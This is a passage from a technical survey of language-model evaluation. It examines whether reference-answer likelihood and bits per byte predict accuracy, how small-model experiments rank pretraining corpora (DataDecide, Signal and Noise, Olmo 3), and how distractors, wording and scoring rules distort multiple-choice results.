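A change in the training data can alter the relation between likelihood and accuracy even if the questions stay the same. Suppose a model trained on one mixture of data has a total answer mass of 0.15 and an answer share of 0.8, while a model trained on another has a mass of 0.60 and a share of 0.2. Both give the reference answer a probability of 0.12, but on a question with four options, the first is certain to be right and the second certain to be wrong. A mixture with many more quizzes could plausibly have this kind of effect if the model learns the form of an answer from it faster than the facts.

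The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. The Llama 3 developers used the same curve for models trained on different data and with a different tokenizer, and the forecast for ARC Challenge was still good. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) uses a curve of this type, with validation losses in place of reference likelihood, to predict the accuracy of models trained on candidate data mixtures. This method depends on the curve holding across the mixtures it compares.

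Krajewski and colleagues tested their direct formula by training a second set of models on C4 alone. On eight of the twelve benchmarks, accuracy rose more than ten points above chance, and the formula again fitted well once they had estimated new constants. On mathematics and programming, the new models scored no better than chance because C4 contains little relevant text. A forecast using the old constants would have been badly wrong on some tasks.

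Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison between training datasets. They examined two groups of models from Gadre and colleagues, one trained on C4 and the other on RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups had the same relation between loss and accuracy on HellaSwag. When they measured it on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed much more accurate for a given loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, changing the text reversed which training data looked better. Reference likelihood avoids this choice because the benchmark supplies the text, but it can't avoid the effect of the training data on wrong answers.

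*K2-Horizon* (2026) compared three pretraining mixtures for a family of open models. In test runs with 1.5-billion-parameter models, the mixture with the most instruction-style data had the best average over 13 benchmarks, and the one with the most web text had the worst. A two-step forecast ranked the mixtures in the opposite order. The forecast used losses on ten validation sets and the model's loss on answers it had generated itself, so it wasn't a test of reference likelihood. The disagreement doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because the training runs differed in length and the small models' ranking might not hold for larger ones.

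A later stage of training also changes the data, and usually the learning rate. Near the end of pretraining, many developers lower the learning rate while training on a small amount of high-quality text, a stage called annealing. When the Llama 3 developers included the GSM8K training questions in this stage, their 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K, while the 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. A forecast based on total compute would miss such a gain, because annealing adds little compute. A forecast based on likelihood might predict it, if the developer measured the likelihood again after annealing and the earlier curve still applied. Bhagia and colleagues didn't test this, because they evaluated their target models before annealing. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on an extra 50 billion tokens at a falling learning rate to match the small models' schedule.

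After pretraining, the method seems to break down. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured bits per byte in four families of models that had already undergone instruction tuning and similar training. They judged the two-step forecast infeasible because the scores followed model size much less regularly than in the Delphi family. Preference training shows how the second step could also fail. During the DPO training of GPT-2 Medium, good responses became less likely, but their lead over bad ones grew. A curve fitted before that training would have predicted worse choices from the falling likelihood.

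## Controlled experiments on choosing training data

A developer choosing between two sets of training data only needs to know which will produce the better model, so they don't have to convert bits per byte into a forecast of a large model's accuracy. The evidence for reference likelihood is strongest for this use. In an experiment with more than a thousand models, the probabilities that very small models gave to right answers predicted which data would make a larger model more accurate, usually at least as well as the small models' own accuracy did.

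### 25 corpora and 1,050 models

For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 corpora. Some were well-known collections of web text, such as C4 and RefinedWeb. Others were variants of one collection, such as Dolma without its code or its Reddit posts, or a web crawl filtered more strictly for quality. On each corpus, the team trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size. The 1,050 models took about 820,000 GPU-hours. A full run used 100 training tokens per parameter, or about 100 billion tokens for the largest models. To save compute, the team stopped the second and third runs early at every size but the largest.

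Developers normally choose a corpus based on small experiments and train one large model on it, so they never learn whether another corpus would have been better. Magnusson and colleagues trained a large model on each of their 25 corpora, which let them check every choice the small models might have led to.

They measured decision accuracy, the fraction of pairs of corpora that small models rank in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models do. Guessing gets half of the 300 pairs right, and a decision accuracy of 80% means 240 correct choices. The team ranked the large models by their accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, using answer-text scoring and averaging over the three seeds. The averaging matters because a large model's accuracy can vary noticeably by chance. On most benchmarks, the standard deviation between runs on the same corpus was as high as 2 percentage points for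 some corpora.

Ranking by the average accuracy of small models with 150 million parameters put about 80% of pairs in the right order, using about 2% of the large models' compute. The team also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several sizes, including two-step forecasts like those of Bhagia and colleagues, but none led to better choices for the same compute. The standard version's forecasts were off by 3.1 points on average, which is respectable but can easily put a close pair in the wrong order. Partly trained models were as useful as finished smaller models that had used the same compute.

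### Five ways to score a small model

The team then tested whether another score on the small models could predict the large models' accuracy better than accuracy itself. It compared five, each averaged over the questions in a benchmark:

| Name in the paper | Score on one question | Effect of a more probable wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct Prob | Probability of the reference answer | None |
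| Total Prob | Total answer mass | Raises the score |
| Norm Correct Prob | Answer share | Lowers the score |
| Margin | Probability of the reference answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer | Lowers the score if that answer is the strongest rival |
| Accuracy | 1 if the reference answer is the most probable, otherwise 0 | Lowers the score if that answer takes the lead |

Correct Prob averages reference likelihood as plain probabilities rather than logarithms. The team adjusted all five scores for answer length in characters. The paper's formula divides the probability by the length, whereas the usual method divides the logarithm of the probability. Other length adjustments gave similar trends.

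For most small model sizes, Correct Prob and Total Prob were at least as good as any other score for choosing between corpora, and they were clearly better on five of the ten benchmarks. With these scores, decision accuracy exceeded 80% on several benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, using only 0.01% of the large models' compute, roughly enough to train a 10-million-parameter model. Hangya and colleagues, who followed single training runs, had found nearly the opposite.

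The margin and the answer share changed with scale much as accuracy did. Both are continuous, so Correct Prob's advantage can't come merely from replacing right-or-wrong marks with a smooth score. It must come from ignoring the probability the model gives to wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues' result for the Brier score also suggests this.

Total Prob's success is more surprising, because this score doesn't use the answer key. Yet it predicted which training corpus would lead to more right answers about as well as the probability of the right answers did.

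The order tended to reverse once the small models had used more than about a tenth of the large models' compute, which happens at around 300 million parameters. Accuracy, margin and answer share then overtook Correct Prob and Total Prob, whose decision accuracy sometimes fell. Part of this reversal is inevitable because the large models' accuracy determines which corpus counts as the winner. As the small models approach the large ones in size, measuring their accuracy comes closer to repeating the same measurement. Reference likelihood can still disagree with accuracy when the models are the same size.

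The experiment doesn't show when a developer with a much larger target should switch scores. The reversal might depend on how close the small model is to its target, or on whether the small model is good enough to tell right answers from wrong ones. For a 30-billion-parameter target, these two explanations would imply switching at very different small-model sizes.

Reference likelihood succeeded most clearly on programming benchmarks. Small models solve so few of the problems in HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, that ranking corpora by their accuracy was little better than chance. Using Correct Prob for the small models raised decision accuracy to about 80%, even though the team still ranked the large models by whether their programs worked.

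On two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and Minerva MATH, neither score did much better than chance. But when the team ranked the large models by Correct Prob too, instead of accuracy, decision accuracy exceeded 80%. The large models may have solved so few problems that their ranking by accuracy was mostly luck, and their probabilities could then be a better way to compare the corpora. But giving a high probability to someone else's solution may also have little to do with solving the problem. Magnusson and colleagues left open whether this change of target is justified.

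### Why ignoring wrong answers can help

Whether a small experiment ranks two corpora correctly depends on how far apart their scores are and how much those scores vary by chance. Suppose the true difference is d, and the score of each run varies around its true value with a standard deviation of σ. If the variation follows a normal distribution, one run on each corpus gives the right order with probability

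Φ(d ÷ (σ × √2))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the difference equals the standard deviation, the order is right 76% of the time. If it is three times as large, the order is right 98% of the time. A score can therefore improve decisions either by spreading the corpora further apart or by varying less between runs. Magnusson and colleagues found that when Correct Prob helped, it had often done one of these. With 150-million-parameter models, it had little variation between runs on HellaSwag and a wide spread between corpora on Social IQa.

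Comparing right answers with wrong ones is unlikely to help in choosing training data when the model is weak. A 10-million-parameter model can barely tell the answers to a science question apart, so its top-ranked answer may depend on the random seed or on which answer contains more common words. Its accuracy is then close to chance regardless of the training corpus, and most of the variation is noise.

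The model may still have learned something about the subject. In an invented example, models trained on corpus A give the reference answer an average probability of 0.010 and its strongest rival 0.012, while models trained on corpus B give them 0.030 and 0.033. Reference likelihood is three times higher for B. The margin, which is the reference answer's probability minus the rival's, is slightly better for A (−0.002 against −0.003), but the difference is so small that another seed could reverse it. Subtracting the rival's probability removes the increase that both answers share, which is nearly all that distinguishes the corpora at this size.

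Their common factor is mostly the model's familiarity with the subject. A model that has read a lot of science gives more probability to scientific terms, including those in wrong answers. Magnusson and colleagues suggest this explanation for Total Prob, which they interpret as a sign that the model has seen text on the benchmark's subject. In the share and mass identity, small models differ mainly in total answer mass, and the answer share adds noise. As models grow, the share starts to reflect real knowledge, which would explain why scores that count wrong answers against the model eventually catch up.

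So reference likelihood seems to work at small scale partly because it measures familiarity with a subject as well as the ability to choose correctly. A corpus that makes small models familiar with a subject will usually also teach larger models the right answers. This was often true of these 25 corpora, most of which came from ordinary web text and similar sources, but it may not be true of others. For example, both Correct Prob and Total Prob might favour a quiz-heavy corpus with unreliable answers.

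### Signal and noise

*Signal and Noise* turns the comparison of spread and variation into a number that a developer can calculate for any benchmark:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ mean score

noise = standard deviation of the score over the last few checkpoints ÷ mean score

The team measured signal across models trained with similar compute, and noise across the checkpoints of a single run, which requires no extra training. To check that this was a fair substitute for repeating runs, the team trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting weights and ten with the data in different orders. Benchmarks that varied more between checkpoints also varied more between runs (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). The variation between checkpoints can be large, as on ARC Challenge, where one model's accuracy ranged over 1.7 points within its last 30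 checkpoints.

Using the DataDecide models, the team found a correlation of 0.791 between a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio and its decision accuracy. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with decision accuracy. The team then replaced each benchmark's usual score, such as multiple-choice accuracy or the fraction of programs that work, with the bits per byte of the reference answers. The table shows some of the results. The decision accuracies are for using 150-million-parameter models to predict the ranking of the 1-billion-parameter models.

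| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio: usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio: bits per byte | Decision accuracy: usual score | Decision accuracy: bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| Social IQa | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.5 | 41.9 | 68.7% | 65.7% |
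| BoolQ | 1.5 | 64.8 | 47.7% | 62.3% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |

The paper reports that bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90.0% of 30 benchmarks. This slightly overstates the result because it counts two ties as improvements, along with 25 actual improvements. Accuracy declined on the other three benchmarks. All 11 mathematics and programming benchmarks improved, often by a large margin.

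A higher signal-to-noise ratio doesn't always lead to better decisions, though. On CommonsenseQA, the ratio rose nearly eightfold, but decision accuracy fell by three points. On BoolQ, bits per byte had one of the highest ratios of any benchmark, but still ranked only 62% of pairs correctly. On HellaSwag, the ratio hardly changed, but decision accuracy rose by 21 points. The ratio helps show which benchmarks are too noisy to use, but it poorly predicts how much a particular benchmark will gain from a change of scoring method.

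Developers can also reduce noise while still including the wrong answers in the score. Averaging a model's last five checkpoints improved most decisions slightly. Smoothing the scores over training also made it easier to tell, partway through, which of two models would finish ahead. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points.

The advantage of bits per byte may even disappear for an overall score when checkpoints are averaged. In one set of results in the paper, decision accuracy for the 30-benchmark average is 77% with the usual scores and 71% with bits per byte. In another set, apparently without averaging checkpoints, the figures are 77% and 84%. This discrepancy is a reason to trust the results for single benchmarks more than those for the overall average.

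### Agreement of a score with itself

These gains mean much less if the team also ranked the large models by bits per byte. In that case, the results show that bits per byte gives similar rankings for small and large models, but not that it predicts which model will answer more questions correctly. A score that only measured how much Python a corpus contained would also give similar rankings at both sizes.

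The team doesn't state which score it used for the large models, but it was almost certainly bits per byte. The formula for decision accuracy applies the same score to small and large models. The paper also describes an experiment that averages checkpoints of the small models, the large models or both, with all scores in bits per byte. Its results for mathematics and programming almost exactly match those in the table above.

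The mathematics results also fit this reading. In DataDecide, the probability of the reference answer was nearly useless for predicting the large models' accuracy in mathematics, but it predicted their reference probabilities more than 80% of the time. Decision accuracies of 77% on GSM8K and 90% on Minerva MATH are therefore plausible only if the large models were compared by reference probability rather than accuracy.

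DataDecide is therefore the better evidence of validity, since it ranked the large models by accuracy whichever score it used for the small ones. The difference between the two papers' results on programming tasks gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Reference likelihood predicted which of two large models would be more accurate for about 80% of pairs, and which would have lower bits per byte for about 95%. The papers used the same models, so they are not independent tests, and most of the researchers on both worked at the Allen Institute for AI.

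The other main result in *Signal and Noise* has a similar limitation. The team used models of up to about 1 billion parameters to forecast the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model, and reports that the relative error was lower for bits per byte than for the usual score on 73.3% of benchmarks, though the full results suggest 23 of 30, or 76.7%. Using bits per byte reduced the error from 4.3% to 0.4% on MMLU and from 38.6% to 5.9% on GSM8K.

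But these are errors in forecasting two different things. Forecasting bits per byte takes only the first step of the two-step method, while forecasting accuracy takes both. The smaller errors for bits per byte confirm that the first step is usually easier to get right, but they don't show that a developer will get a better estimate of accuracy.

### Two suites for Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* describes how the same institute used these findings to build its Olmo 3 models. The developers set up two collections of benchmarks. They used Base Easy, which measures the bits per byte of reference answers, for experiments with models of up to about 1 billion parameters. For decisions about the final pretraining run and the stage after it, they used Base Main, which has ordinary scores, including multiple-choice accuracy, exact matches of short answers, and whether generated programs pass their tests. Both draw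 on largely the same benchmarks, so mainly the type of score changes with model size.

To decide where each suite was useful, the developers tested 25 small models from Bhagia and colleagues' study and 70 open models from other sources. Base Easy could distinguish between models of the size used in their data experiments, where many ordinary scores were still at chance. The largest models still had room to improve on Base Main. *Signal and Noise* gives another reason to switch suites as models get larger. For the usual score on Minerva MATH, the signal-to-noise ratio was 2.3 among models trained with about as much compute as the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and 9.3 among those trained with about as much as the 7-billion-parameter version.

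The developers also used Base Easy to choose the proportions of different kinds of text in the training data. They trained many 30-million-parameter models, each on 3 billion tokens of a different mixture, and measured bits per byte on each task. For each task, they then fitted a formula that predicts bits per byte from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted average. Because the amount of text was limited, they considered only mixtures that would repeat no source more than about four to seven times.

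This search relies more heavily on the score than DataDecide did, because it looks for the mixture with the best score, whereas DataDecide compared existing corpora. If some kind of text makes answers more probable without helping a model choose between them, the search will tend to add more of it. The developers kept most question-and-answer data out of the first stage of training, which reduced this risk. They did so partly because such data has an outsized effect on test results and could confuse comparisons between other sources.

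Heineman (2026), in *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo*, gives an example of why the developers didn't rely on loss on general text. After 500 billion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the Olmo 3 data had better bits per byte on mathematics and Python problems than one trained on the OLMo 2 data, but a worse loss on C4, so a developer who looked only at C4 would have preferred the older data.

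The finished models support the choice. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 solved 40.0% of the MATH problems, against 19.1% for its predecessor, and 43.6% of the MBPP problems, against 21.2%. It also did better on all four benchmarks that the developers had held back until release, as did the 32-billion-parameter version. However, the later stage of training included a lot of mathematics and code, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing data by bits per byte.

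The developers also removed BoolQ from their suites because models tended to switch between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no. As the table shows, bits per byte gives a very steady score on BoolQ, but the score was still of little use for choosing data.

### When the two scores pick different winners

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) reports both kinds of score for models trained repeatedly on the same limited text. It compares training methods rather than corpora, but the developer faces the same problem. Bits per byte generally gave smoother curves than accuracy. Where those curves had a clear best point, it was at batches of about 64 sequences per training step, which closely matched the best point for loss on held-out text.

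In one comparison, though, the two scores disagreed. Min trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using larger batches, both with and without DiLoCo, a method in which several copies of a model train separately and periodically combine their changes. The table shows the results after 5,722 steps, with lower bits per byte being better.

| Training method | HellaSwag: accuracy | HellaSwag: bits per byte | Eight benchmarks: accuracy | Eight benchmarks: bits per byte |
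|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 512 | 40.71% | 0.8980 | 45.72% | 1.3078 |
| Batches of 1,024 | 43.20% | 0.9042 | 45.56% | 1.3655 |
| Batches of 1,024 with DiLoCo | 45.81% | 0.9029 | 46.97% | 1.3435 |

Batches of 512 have the best bits per byte on HellaSwag and on the average of all eight benchmarks. DiLoCo has the best accuracy on both, by 5.1 points on HellaSwag, which Min considers the most reliable of the eight. The table somewhat overstates DiLoCo's performance, because Min tried four versions of it and reported the best result for each score separately. But the ranking of the two methods without DiLoCo also reverses on HellaSwag, where batches of 512 have the best bits per byte of the three methods and the worst accuracy.

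This is a single comparison, and DiLoCo led on both scores after 1,907 and 3,815 steps. Still, a developer who chose by final bits per byte would have picked the model that got the fewest HellaSwag questions right. The more accurate models gave the right endings slightly less probability on average, so they may have been better at ruling out the wrong ones.

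## When the listed alternatives mislead

In Min's comparison, accuracy looked like the better guide because it takes wrong answers into account. This holds only if the wrong answers are well chosen and the result doesn't depend heavily on their wording or the scoring rule. When researchers changed the options, the wording or the scoring rule but kept the model the same, accuracy often changed by more than the differences developers hope to detect.

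### Two words for one answer

A second wording of the right answer, such as "It was Norway", lowers reference likelihood and can also make multiple-choice scoring pick the wrong option. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) illustrates the problem with the question "Who barks?" and a vocabulary of three words. The model gives "dog" a probability of 0.3, "puppy" 0.3 and "cat" 0.4. The right animal gets 0.6 in total, but the only options listed are "dog" and "cat", so multiple-choice scoring picks "cat" and marks the model wrong.

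Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem in *Surface Form Competition*. In one of their examples, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the right option is "Whirlpool bath". A model is more likely to write "Bathtub", which lowers the probability of the right option even though "Bathtub" isn't listed. Their correction is similar to subtracting the answer's log-likelihood without the question, but it subtracts the log-likelihood after a neutral piece of the prompt, such as "the answer is:". If adding the question raises the probability of "dog" from 0.1 to 0.3 and that of "cat" from 0.3 to 0.4 (invented numbers), "dog" wins because its probability triples while that of "cat" rises by only a third.

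The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the largest GPT-3 model under three scoring rules.

| Benchmark | Raw probability | Averaged per token | Corrected for neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The correction gained 25 points over raw probability on OpenBookQA but lost 10 on ARC Easy. Holtzman and colleagues also rearranged a test of causes and effects so that the model scored the same text after each option, which removes competition between wordings. All the scoring rules then did well, so competition seems to cause errors. But it can't explain all the errors on HellaSwag, where averaging over tokens beat the correction by 24 points.

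### Putting more probability on the list

If competition were the main problem, moving probability from unlisted strings to the listed answers should raise accuracy. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, tested this with six models on three benchmarks. They first worked out when competition could matter at all. If M is the total answer mass, the probability outside the list is 1 − M. Even if all of it belonged to other wordings of the second-placed answer, that answer couldn't overtake the first as long as

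1 − M < P(first) − P(second)

Suppose the top two listed alternatives have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, and the others have zero. The 0.10 outside the list is less than the 0.20 gap between the top two, so the choice is safe. The invented Norway checkpoint's choice is far from safe, because 0.83 lies outside the list and the gap is only 0.05.

Showing the model lettered options after one worked example raised the total probability mass on the answer options to nearly 1 in every model, but it didn't always improve accuracy. Across prompts on MMLU, the rank correlation between this mass and accuracy was 1.00 for the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 but −0.84 for OPT 30B, which had no instruction tuning.

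Wiegreffe and colleagues also separated the effect of the options from that of the question. On MMLU, showing the options without the question raised the average mass from about zero to 67%. Adding the question raised it by only about 3 points more, but raised accuracy by about 12 points. The options therefore account for most of the mass, and the question mainly changes the right answer's share of it. A prompt that raises total answer mass may do little to improve the model's choices.

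Holtzman and colleagues' correction improved accuracy whenever the prompt left out the options, but usually lowered it for the strongest models. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommended it for plain base models, a category that includes half-trained checkpoints. Later evidence on using it to track training runs is less favourable.

### Rewording the options

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, tested the effect of wording directly. They had a language model paraphrase every answer, then scored each version. When they replaced only the right answer with its most probable paraphrase, the accuracy of their English models rose by about 8 points at 1 billion parameters and 14 points at 3 and 8 billion. (The paper's introduction gives a smaller gain of 5 to 8 points.) When they replaced only the distractors, accuracy fell by 12 or 13 points.

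Part of both effects is inevitable, because choosing the best of about six wordings for one answer and allowing the other options only one favours that answer even if the wordings differ at random. The fairer test, which gives every option its best wording, changed the English models' accuracy by about three points at most. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.5% on ARC Easy and rose from 33.5% to 34.4% on MMLU. The original wording evidently hurts the model on some questions and helps it on others, where the distractors are awkwardly phrased.

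Comparisons between models are more easily distorted. The team trained another English model on text that a language model had translated into Spanish and back. With the original options, this model was 2.3 points less accurate than the ordinary model on ARC Easy and 4.4 points less accurate on HellaSwag. With the best wording for every option, it was only 0.1 points behind on ARC Easy and was 1.3 points ahead on HellaSwag. The team treats the two models as having identical knowledge, which is a little optimistic, since translating the text twice probably loses some information. Still, a developer comparing ordinary web text with rewritten text could easily mistake a difference in style for one in knowledge. Reference likelihood is probably more prone to this mistake than accuracy is, because accuracy compares the right answer with distractors written in the benchmark's style, which can cancel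 some of the effect.

### One model, several accuracies

The scoring rule can matter as much as the wording. In one of Janeiro and colleagues' tests, the 1-billion-parameter English model scored 71.6% on ARC Easy with raw likelihood, 66.6% when they divided it by the number of characters, 65.7% when they divided it by the number of tokens, and 61.2% when they corrected for each answer's probability without the question. Its lead over a matching Spanish model ranged from 4.4 to 8.0 points under these rules, and disappeared when the models wrote their own answers. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier compared five methods on questions about irony, metaphor and similar uses of language, and found that none was clearly the best for all four models.

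These choices can reverse a decision about training data. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six Norwegian models with 2 billion parameters that differed only in their training text. One evaluation measured accuracy with answer texts. The other used the probability of the right option letter, and also normalised and combined the scores differently. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of −0.6, so 12 of the 15 pairs of models were in opposite orders. This somewhat exaggerates the risk for a careful developer, because the second evaluation relies on letters, which models this small have barely learned to use.

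Qian and colleagues then compared many evaluation setups on 26 such models in four languages. A setup did well if scores rose steadily during training, were clearly above chance, and ranked the models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. The probability of the reference answer alone won 93% of its comparisons with other scores, while accuracy won 6%. In three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they won 63% and 37%. On small models, scores corrected for the answer's probability without the question won only 18% of comparisons on steady improvement, a good reason not to use them to track training. The team acknowledges that none of the three criteria shows whether a score is valid.

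*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compares eight small models with compressed copies of themselves, which store the weights less precisely. This is closer to comparing two checkpoints. The table shows how 4-bit compression changed one model's accuracy on the same 2,000 questions from HaluEval, where the model has to prefer a correct answer to a made-up one.

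| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Answer texts, averaged per token | +9.8 |
| Answer texts, summed | +0.8 |
| Option letters, original order | −13.6 |
| Option letters, averaged over both orders | −7.3 |

A developer could conclude from this table that compression helped, did nothing or did serious harm. Across all the models and tests, the changes measured with answer texts had a correlation of 0.10 with those measured with letters, although measurement noise alone would have lowered a perfect correlation only to about 0.77.

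Option position explains part of this. HaluEval's files always list the right answer first. With letters, the smallest model scored 97.5% in that order and 0.5% with the order reversed, so it was choosing the first option nearly every time. Compression changed how strongly models preferred a position, and when the right answer is always first, such a change looks like a change in knowledge. But even when Abbas and colleagues averaged over different orders of the options, the correlation with answer-text scoring was only 0.13. The size of the effect may be different between training checkpoints, because compression is not training and these models had already been instruction-tuned. The same kind of shift could still happen there, especially while a model is learning to use letters.

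### Scores for answers the model would not give

Multiple-choice scoring always returns a result, even when the model would never write any of the listed answers. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a prompt that quotes a reading question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asks how many of 100 readers would get the question right. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, but many models began by answering the quoted question. In Qwen3-4B, the median total probability of the five permitted answers was about 3 in 10¹⁵, yet dividing each answer's probability by the total still produced an ordinary-looking forecast.

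Averaged over three Qwen3 models, those forecasts had an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing. (AUC measures how well a score separates two groups, and guessing gets 0.5.) When the team started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the median total probability of the numbers rose above one half in all nine models tested, and the average AUC for the three Qwen3 models rose to 0.62. Even then, the forecasts' squared error was slightly worse than that of always forecasting 50%.

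So a high total answer mass doesn't guarantee a good score. A score can also be useful when the mass is low, as another of the team's tests showed. In that test, models judged whether their own answers to TriviaQA questions were true. "True" and "False" together had a median probability below one in ten million, yet their relative probability separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUC of 0.86.

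Ordinary benchmark prompts rarely contain two competing instructions, so this exact failure should be uncommon in monitoring. But it shows a weakness of the answer share, which leaves out total answer mass. Reporting the mass as well takes no extra work, because the tester has already computed the probability of every option. Reference likelihood has an advantage here, because a model answering some other question will usually give the reference answer a noticeably low probability.

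### Distractors that are too easy

A distractor makes a question harder only if the model might choose it. Random distractors, such as "Ballet" in Hangya and colleagues' first attempt at the Norway question, can be so irrelevant that a model needs no knowledge of the answer to reject them. Published benchmarks have a similar problem. An early GPT model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, and many of them are poor.

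In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had a language model check all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation set, and compared a sample of its judgments with people's. The model flagged utterly implausible wrong endings in 85% of questions. It found grammatical or spelling mistakes among the wrong endings in 69% of questions, but in only 24% of right endings.

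The team then removed the text that the ending is supposed to continue, or replaced it with "Lorem ipsum" filler. About 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Llama 3.2 1B chose correctly on 62% of questions with the text and about 47% without it, where guessing would get 25%. It also did better when the right ending was the longest (72%) than when it wasn't (59%). HellaSwag accuracy therefore partly measures how well a model recognises clumsy writing. This weakens the case for preferring accuracy to bits per byte in Min's comparison, where the two disagreed most clearly on HellaSwag.

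Other benchmarks have similar cues. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* reports that a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to pick the right answer from the options alone reached 87% on HellaSwag and 39% on MMLU, when guessing gets 25% on both. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, many of them written by a language model, it reached 41%, when guessing gets 10%. These results show that the cues exist, but they don't show that an ordinary checkpoint uses them. Without the fine-tuning, the same model still got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, more than twice chance.

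Some cues to the right answer can be used without a language model. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) always chose the option whose subject was most prevalent in related Wikipedia passages. This beat guessing by up to 9 percentage points on science and university exam questions. A model could therefore gain a little accuracy just by learning which subjects are common.

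### Do models make the mistakes people expect?

Plausible distractors avoid the problem of irrelevance, but the people who write them have to guess which mistakes a model will make. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared models' errors with students' errors on 3,202 four-option questions. In models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the correlation between the probability of a wrong option and the fraction of students who chose it was 0.28 to 0.37 when options were scored by letter, and 0.13 to 0.18 when they were scored by answer text. When a model chose a wrong letter, it picked the students' most common mistake about half the time or slightly more, compared with a third of the time for a random pick among the three wrong options.

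So distractors based on common human mistakes are better than random ones, but they are an unreliable guide to which wrong answers a model is likely to choose. The study also couldn't detect mistakes that weren't among the listed answers, so models and students may differ more than the study measured.

Distractors written by another model might be closer to the wrong answers a model would give without a list. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a benchmark of nonverbal social reasoning in early childhood, includes questions with one distractor written by an expert and two by a language model. If models picked wrong options at random, the two generated distractors would account for two thirds of the errors, but they accounted for more. This is modest evidence that generated distractors can be tempting, at least in this narrow field, but it doesn't show that they match the answers a model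 would give on its own.

### Comparing free answers with the reference

Answer matching removes the list of alternatives and has a second language model compare a written answer with the reference answer. The study that advocates this method tested it on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions whose written answers a program can check reliably. The table shows how well each method agreed with the program on which questions Qwen2.5-7B got right, measured by Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

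| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.97 |
| Multiple choice with the options in the prompt | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice by the likelihood of answer texts | 0.07 |

In 85% of the cases where ordinary multiple choice disagreed with the program, multiple choice marked the question right although the model's own answer was wrong. Answer matching also agreed closely with human graders on questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and it changed the ranking of several models.

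The 0.07 is alarming for anyone who monitors training by scoring answer texts, but mathematics is an especially hard case for that method because the model can't work the problem out first. The figure also measures agreement on single questions from one finished model. A developer following a training run mostly needs the average score to move in the right direction, and in Hangya and colleagues' study it usually did.

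Answer matching needs questions that have a single correct answer and make sense without options. Filtering for these removed more than half of the questions. The researchers found that answer matching cost no more than multiple choice in which models write out their reasoning before choosing. Like other generative tests, though, it is slower than scoring a few short answers and of little use on checkpoints that don't yet answer questions.

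### Errors that nobody listed

Multiple-choice scoring catches a high-probability wrong answer only if that answer is listed, in roughly the wording the model is most likely to produce. Suppose a later checkpoint gives Norway a probability of 0.20, Italy 0.09, Germany 0.05 and Poland 0.01, but gives Portugal, which isn't listed, 0.30. Multiple-choice scoring marks the checkpoint right, with an answer share of 57% and Norway ahead of Italy by 0.11. But if each answer is a single token, greedy decoding produces "Portugal".

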